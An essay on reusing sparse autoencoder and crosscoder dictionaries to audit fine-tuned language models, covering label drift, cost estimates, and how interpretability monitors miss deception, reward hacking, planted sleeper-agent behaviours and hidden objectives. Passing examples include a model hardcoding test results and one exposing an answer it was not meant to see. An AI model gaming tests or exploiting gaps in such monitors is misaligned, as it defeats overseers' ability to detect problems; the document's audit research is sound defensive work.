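#### Why a "new" latent may be old

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the penalty can make an old concept look new.

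They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with a value of 1, and its concept has strength $c$ in one of the models. The best length $n$ for that model's decoder direction minimises $(c-n)^2 + \lambda n$, which gives

$$n = \max(0,\; c - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the target model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.15 in the source model, its direction there has length zero. The concept then looks new in the crosscoder, though fine-tuning only made it stronger.

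The other is latent decoupling, in which a concept present in both models is split into separate latents. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty each time it fires with a value of 1. Two latents that fire together, each with a direction for only one model, also add 2 in total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor merging them, and an auditor would think that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

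A comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version measured how often the standard crosscoder wrongly marks a latent as specific to the chat model. The test calculated how much of the base model's activations each marked latent could explain. Most of the 3,176 marked latents explained too much of them to count as new.

They fix this by replacing the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without a length penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because that uses two of the limited places. With this change, most latents marked as chat-specific were in fact chat-specific.

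Minder and colleagues confirmed this with an intervention. They added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much this closed the gap with the chat model's own output. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of replies, while the other half closed 6 percent. With the standard penalty, ranking latents by the length of their directions didn't identify the ones that did most to close the gap.

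Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, address a different problem. Model-specific latents often fire on unrelated things, because a shared latent can reduce the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, a model-specific one has to cover more to be worth learning. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared, with a much lower penalty, to absorb what the models have in common. The remaining model-specific latents became easier to interpret. In a comparison with a sleeper agent, about 90 percent of them concerned the behaviour it had learned.

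#### Does a shared latent mean the same thing in both models?

A shared latent can mean different things in the two models, even though it fires on the same text for both, because the crosscoder gives it one value for the pair. For example, the source part of its encoder might respond to real threats and the target part to fictional threats. The latent would fire on both, and its label would probably be "threats", which hides the difference. Training discourages this because the latent would add its direction to each model's reconstruction on passages where it doesn't belong, but for a rare latent the extra error would be tiny. An auditor can check by calculating the encoder's two dot products separately, which shows which model makes the latent fire on each passage.

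Lindsey and colleagues found that the two decoder directions pointed almost the same way for nearly all shared latents, and they take this as a sign that the concept and its function are the same in both models. For a few thousand latents, however, the directions had little in common or even pointed in opposite ways. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, but they didn't investigate. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such latents often fire on a single token in a specific context.

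A concept that drifts could also end up outside the shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial data in which some concepts occurred in both models but not always on the same text. Concepts that rarely occurred in both models at once came out as separate latents for each model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for real models, where their crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now appears in different places. They studied chat-specific latents and left the shared ones mostly unexplored, so there is little direct evidence about how many shared latents have a single meaning.

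### Starting again from scratch

A new SAE trained only on the target model avoids inherited labels, because latents with the same index in the old and new dictionaries are unrelated. Matching latents by direction and copying the labels across often fails, even when the model hasn't changed.

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs with different starting weights by pairing their latents to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, 42 percent of latents were shared. Even across nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

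Separate training runs agree less on their latents when the dictionary is larger. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92 percent of latents had a match in another run when the dictionary had 512 latents, but only 55 percent did with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend, and also found that longer training improved agreement while allowing more latents to fire reduced it.

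A latent with no match in another SAE can still have a good label. One such latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The closest latent in the other SAE fired on a few characters inside longer words. An auditor who retrained the SAE might therefore lose a latent they relied on, and could wrongly conclude that the concept had disappeared from the model.

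Sometimes the concept is still there but divided differently among the latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tried to rebuild each decoder direction of one SAE from the directions of another trained with a different seed. A single direction was enough for only 20 percent. The others needed a combination of several directions or couldn't be rebuilt accurately. A label can't be copied from one latent to a weighted sum of others.

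Latents with labels about meaning tend to be somewhat more stable across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the labels of stable latents, which reappeared in nearly every run, with those of unstable latents, which almost never did. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader topics, which are closer to what safety auditors look for. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from latents that had appeared in several runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents.

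That approach requires training several SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible shortcut, a classifier that uses six statistics to predict whether a latent will reappear. It is designed so that researchers can fit it on one model and apply it to larger models or another model family. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues released versions of some SAEs trained with different seeds, so an auditor can check directly whether a particular latent reappears.

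A retrained dictionary may also lack a latent that the source SAE had only because it was trained with a different seed. To check for this, the auditor should train a second SAE on the source model with a new seed. If the latent is missing there too, its absence from the retrained dictionary is not evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

### Which option to choose

The choice depends on how well the frozen SAE reconstructs the target model's activations, how well new feature labels score on them, and what the auditor wants to know.

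| Situation | What to do | Inherited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction is about as good as on the source model, and new labels score well | Keep the SAE frozen and relabel the latents that failed | Keep those that pass a check |
| Reconstruction is clearly worse | Adapt the SAE | Test them again, starting with the latents that moved most |
| New labels score badly even after adaptation, or a needed concept has no latent | Train from scratch, with at least two seeds | Discard |
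| The aim is to find what fine-tuning changed | Train a BatchTopK crosscoder, or adapt in stages if the fine-tuning text is available | Discard with a crosscoder, test again after adapting in stages |

Adapting the frozen SAE has little benefit when it still reconstructs well. After adapting it, even labels that had just passed a check would need to be checked again.

Before training a new dictionary to find a missing concept, the auditor should collect examples of the concept and train three probes on the target model, one on the best few latents, one on all the latents, and one on the raw activations. If only the probe on a few latents fails, the concept is spread across the dictionary, and a new SAE might represent it more cleanly. If the probe on all the latents also fails but the one on raw activations works, the dictionary has lost the information, and retraining is a reasonable next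 step. If all three fail, the layer probably doesn't represent the concept in a form that an SAE could pick out, and the auditor should try another layer before training a new dictionary.

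## What reuse saves in an audit of safety-relevant features

An auditor who builds a new dictionary for every version of a model has to train it and label its features each time. Reusing a dictionary avoids repeating this work, but the auditor then has to check the inherited labels and may still act on a wrong label.

### The training and labelling that reuse avoids

Reuse seems to save the most in training data. In the 2024 Mistral experiment, the researchers adapted the base model's SAE to the chat model on 5 million tokens. The adapted SAE reconstructed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer latents firing per token. Adaptation therefore needed 160 times less data, and frozen reuse needs none. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a stitched SAE can halve training compute when the models differ in size.

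The savings also recur with each checkpoint audited. A developer may want to examine dozens from one training run, and can use a single dictionary for all of them if its labels remain accurate.

But 800 million tokens may be more than a new dictionary needs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. In one comparison, the SAE trained on the fewest tokens scored 0.81 for automated interpretability, and the one trained on the most scored 0.78. According to the paper's subtitle, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features, so a new dictionary trained on fewer tokens may still lack a latent the auditor wants.

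Training one SAE can cost only a few hundred dollars. Gemma Scope used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute for some 400 SAEs, or roughly $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations each. An A100 GPU that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need about 440 hours for that. At $1 an hour, the price *FADE* (2025) assumes in its cost estimates, that is about $440. This leaves out staff time and failed runs, and an SAE for a much larger model would cost more because each token takes more computation.

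Labelling a sparse autoencoder's latents can cost more than training it. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) puts the price at about 2.35 cents per latent with GPT-5.2, so labelling 65,536 latents would cost $1,540. The price depends heavily on the method and the model that writes the labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), labelling with repeated tests costs from 0.6 cents per latent with GPT-4o-mini up to about 12.5 cents with frontier models, or about $390 to $8,200 for the same number of latents.

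### A formula for the saving

The saving from reuse is

$$S = T + L - C - n\,d\,m\,H$$

where $T$ is the cost of training a new dictionary, $L$ the cost of labelling it and $C$ the cost of checking the inherited labels. The last term is the expected cost of wrong labels. The auditor relies on $n$ labels, a share $d$ of them have drifted, the checks miss a share $m$ of those, and each missed one costs $H$.

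New labels can also be wrong, as they were for 19 of the 50 Gemma 2 latents, so $d$ should include only the extra errors caused by reuse.

### Two audits of the same dictionary

Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents. With a dictionary of that size, one auditor might watch 200 latents with labels such as "deception" and "security bypass", while another searches the whole dictionary for anything worrying.

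Suppose training costs $500 and labelling costs 2.35 cents per latent. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, measured the cost of judging labels at about $420 per 2,048 latents, or 20.5 cents each. Suppose also that 5 percent of labels have drifted, and that the judge catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. A person then spends ten minutes on each flagged label, at $60 an hour. The drift rate, error rates, training cost and staff cost are assumptions.

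The first auditor checks the 200 named latents and 300 random ones, and the second checks everything.

| | Watch 200 named latents | Search all 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Training avoided | $500 | $500 |
| Labelling avoided | $1,540 | $1,540 |
| Judging inherited labels | −$103 | −$13,440 |
| Second reading of flagged labels | −$675 | −$88,470 |
| Saving before the cost of wrong labels | $1,262 | −$99,870 |

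After the narrow audit, about three-fifths of the avoided cost is still saved. The open search loses money even without the second reading, which would take one person nearly 1,500 hours. It would also lose money with cheaper judging. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending $45 to score labels for 540 latents. At that rate, judging the whole dictionary would cost about $5,460, more than twice what reuse avoids.

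This comparison assumes that the auditor would trust a new dictionary's labels without checking them. If the auditor checked new labels the same way as reused ones, most of the checking cost would apply to both options. Reuse would then save about $2,000 in the open search, or 2 percent of its total bill.

The narrow audit's saving is also uncertain because it assumes that the alternative is to label an entire new dictionary. An auditor with a list of concepts can instead write contrasting examples and label only the latents that respond. Labelling 200 latents costs about $5, so reuse avoids little more than the $500 training cost, which is less than the $778 spent on checks. Whether a few hundred checks are cheap compared with training, as is often claimed, therefore depends on the model's size. They cost more than training a $500 SAE but far less than training a $50,000 one.

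The $1,262 saving doesn't yet include the cost of wrong labels. Checks would reduce the number of wrong labels among the 200 named latents from 10 to about two. The saving disappears if each remaining wrong label costs more than $631. One mistaken investigation could easily cost that much in staff time, and missing a dangerous behaviour could cost far more. The checks cost about $311, or $39 for each of the eight wrong labels they catch, so skipping them is hard to justify.

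### Making the open search smaller

Few auditors would read all 65,536 labels. They can shortlist the latents whose activity has risen most, as Wang and colleagues did, or those with the largest estimated effect on the output, as *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* does. In that paper, an average prompt to Llama 3.2 1B produced 4,188 firings across the dictionaries used. Labelling a separate latent for each firing would cost about $98, while labelling only the top 100 latents costs $2.35.

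The Boltz-1 study used a different filter, keeping only latents that also appeared in independently trained dictionaries. This would have cut the cost of judging its dictionary from $420 to $43. But in a trial on 141 latents, the filter kept only about 9 of 17 discoveries, going by the published cost per discovery. It also requires training extra dictionaries.

Even a filtered search leaves a lot to read. A June 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. Many concern syntax or particular words and are irrelevant to safety. The post describes an attempt to leave less to interpret by averaging activations over each conversation turn before applying an SAE.

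Any of these filters can also drop a latent that has stopped firing on its old concept.

### When a latent stays silent

A wrong label that causes false alarms wastes time, but someone will probably notice the error when reading the flagged passages. If the latent doesn't activate when the behaviour is present, there are no flagged passages to check, and the auditor may conclude that the behaviour is absent.

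The earlier threat latent example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 5 percent of passages contain a real threat, and the rest have the same mix of fictional threats and ordinary text as before. The table gives the chance that a passage contains a real threat even though the latent didn't fire on it.

| What happened to the latent | Real threats detected | Chance of a real threat after silence |
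|---|---|---|
| Keeps its concept | 88% | 0.6% |
| Activity shift | 45% | 2.8% |
| Semantic drift | 7% | 5.2% |

If a latent that has kept its concept doesn't fire, the risk falls from 5 percent to below 1 percent. The risk rises slightly when the drifted latent doesn't fire, because that latent fires on so many of the harmless fictional threats. An auditor who trusts the drifted latent's old detection rate would underestimate the risk about eightfold.

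An activity shift weakens the reassurance too, and a label check won't reveal it because the label is still correct.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how often frozen monitors missed misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models and tried to identify the checkpoints at which more than 6 percent of replies were misaligned. One monitor measured movement along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Another used a small SAE with 256 latents. Both were tested on predicting the rate of misalignment for training data not used to fit them.

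The trait monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints, while the best SAE monitor missed 69. The SAE monitor also raised false alarms on 50 of the 251 safe checkpoints, compared with 5 for the trait monitor. Freezing alone can't explain the gap, because Nghiem and colleagues also computed the trait directions on the original models and kept them fixed. The results are evidence that a frozen SAE can miss dangerous checkpoints, but not that semantic drift caused the misses, because the SAEs were tiny and the SAE monitor never used labels.

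In a test closer to the problem of reuse, Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the trait monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and then applied it to models whose weights had all changed. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.92, but at the old threshold it missed about 21.5 percent of the dangerous ones. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 3 percent, so an auditor who looked only at false alarms would have thought the monitor was working.

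### Does fine-tuning change safety latents the most?

If fine-tuning changed safety latents more than others, a random spot-check would underestimate the risk in an audit. The evidence is mixed.

Galichin and colleagues found that the latents most associated with harmful requests differed greatly between the base and chat models they compared. But they didn't make the same comparison for another subject, such as cooking or chemistry, so their result doesn't show that safety latents changed more than others.

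Studies of other kinds of training mostly suggest that the changes are related to the training task, as with the maths latents that Zhang and colleagues identified. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed features shared with the base model and suppressed some that only the base model had. The disrupted code latents in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* may be an exception.

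However, the stated task is an unreliable guide to which features training will affect. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad car-maintenance advice activated the toxic persona latent, which has no obvious connection with cars. Harmless training can also move a model along safety-related directions. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers moved Llama 72 percent as far in the space of the seven traits as the dangerous ones did, although the model trained on harmless answers stayed well behaved.

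Safety latents probably change a lot when the training concerns safety, as most chat training does, and sometimes when it doesn't. A direct test would compare the firing overlap of safety latents with that of other latents that fire equally often. Until someone publishes such a test, an auditor has no good reason to assume that safety latents are more or less stable than others, and should check the ones they rely on.

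### Testing for missed detections

Reading passages on which a latent fires can reveal false alarms, but it reveals little about what the latent misses. To measure the misses, the auditor has to run examples of the concept through the target model and count how many make the latent fire.

Writing 100 passages of 200 tokens for each of 200 named concepts takes 4 million output tokens. This costs only $40 at $10 per million, the GPT-4o price quoted in *Semantic Regexes* (2025). If a latent fires on 88 of its concept's 100 passages, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate on this kind of text is about 80 to 93 percent.

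The passages also have to be about as long as the audited text. When Paulo and colleagues split their web text into 256-token pieces, 15 percent of the latents never fired. The share fell to 5 percent when they used 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the SAE.

Realistic examples are harder to get. An auditor looking for deception can easily write a story about a liar, but needs to know whether the latent fires when the model itself deceives someone. Models with deliberately planted behaviours can help, because the auditor knows what they do. If the latent doesn't fire when such a model misbehaves, the auditor can conclude little from it not firing on the audited model. If it does fire, that is weaker evidence about the audited model, because the two models were trained differently.

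Narrow audits can test for both false alarms and missed detections, though the second test needs its own examples. An open search has no list of concepts from which to write those examples, so it can't measure what it misses. This means that although it can find problems, it can't give much assurance that there are none.

### How audits used SAEs in 2025 and 2026

Several published investigations used dictionaries trained on a different version of the model from the one they examined.

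| Investigation | SAE trained on | Models examined |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o base model | Chat model, before and after harmful fine-tuning |
| *AuditBench* | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 models fine-tuned from it |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | One snapshot from post-training | Various early versions |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Four models before fine-tuning | Checkpoints during fine-tuning |

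*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI investigator look for them. Besides chatting with each model, the investigator could use one extra tool. The SAE tool used a ready-made dictionary from Goodfire and listed the latents that fired most strongly on 50 general prompts. The paper's main text describes no check of the latents' labels on the fine-tuned models.

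The sparse autoencoder tool gave little benefit overall, but it helped in one case. The investigator identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without the tool and 8 of 16 with it. Latents labelled as relating to AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator towards the bias, so at least some inherited labels were still useful. Two tools that only prompted the model each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

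Wrong labels may not be the reason for the poor overall result. For a model that cheated on coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE tool listed latents about the input and output formats of programming problems. These were a relevant clue, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't try SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models, so their experiment can't separate the effect of old labels from the investigator's failure to use good ones.

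In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The teams used several tools, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone.

Anthropic tried SAE latents in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and used them on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview in April. For Mythos Preview, it used contrasting pairs of examples to select latents for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. It then sampled transcripts during reinforcement learning and flagged those where a latent's peak activation was in the top 1 percent of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

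This procedure handles false alarms well because every flagged transcript is reviewed again. The published description doesn't include a similar review of unflagged transcripts. The model version used to produce the calibration set also matters, since a shift in activity could make an old threshold too high.

In one case, Anthropic did treat inactive latents as evidence. The model had run a search that exposed an answer it was not supposed to see, and Anthropic suggested that the exposure was accidental because "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search. Latents for cheating and privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, so those latents could still respond in that version of the model. This makes their earlier inactivity more informative, but it doesn't show whether concerning latents that never fired in the transcript could still respond.

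Anthropic also found that the effects of latents often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in a latent's activity was not enough to explain a change in behaviour. Even within a single version of the model, amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to hunt for credentials, so an auditor can't assume that a latent named after a bad action promotes it.

Some work avoids inherited labels by interpreting latents from the text under study. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed SAE to every checkpoint and interprets latents from the prompts and generated tokens on which they fire most strongly. This method can still miss a change in weaker firings.

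By September 2026, Anthropic was using another method for this part of its assessment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation directly into a written explanation. This method doesn't need a fixed list of labels, but a changing model is still a problem. The card states that all the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot.

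### What an audit report should disclose

Naming the snapshot, as Anthropic did, lets readers see that the results may not describe the final model. A report that relies on SAE labels should give more detail:

- the exact model version on which the SAE was trained, the version audited, and any training in between
- which model and text each important label came from, and whether anyone tested it on the audited version
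- how the auditor chose latents for the spot-check, how many failed, how many fired too rarely to judge, and the upper limit on the drift rate
- the firing threshold, and the model version used to set it
- for every conclusion based on silence, how often the latent detected known examples of the concept in the audited version, and where those examples came from

A hypothetical entry for one latent might read: "The label 'concealing an action' comes from the base model. In the audited model, it fitted 46 of 50 passages on which the latent fired. The latent fired on 71 of 100 written examples of concealment, but we had no examples of the model concealing its own actions." A reader could take a firing as a useful warning, and would know that the absence of a firing does not prove that the model hid nothing.
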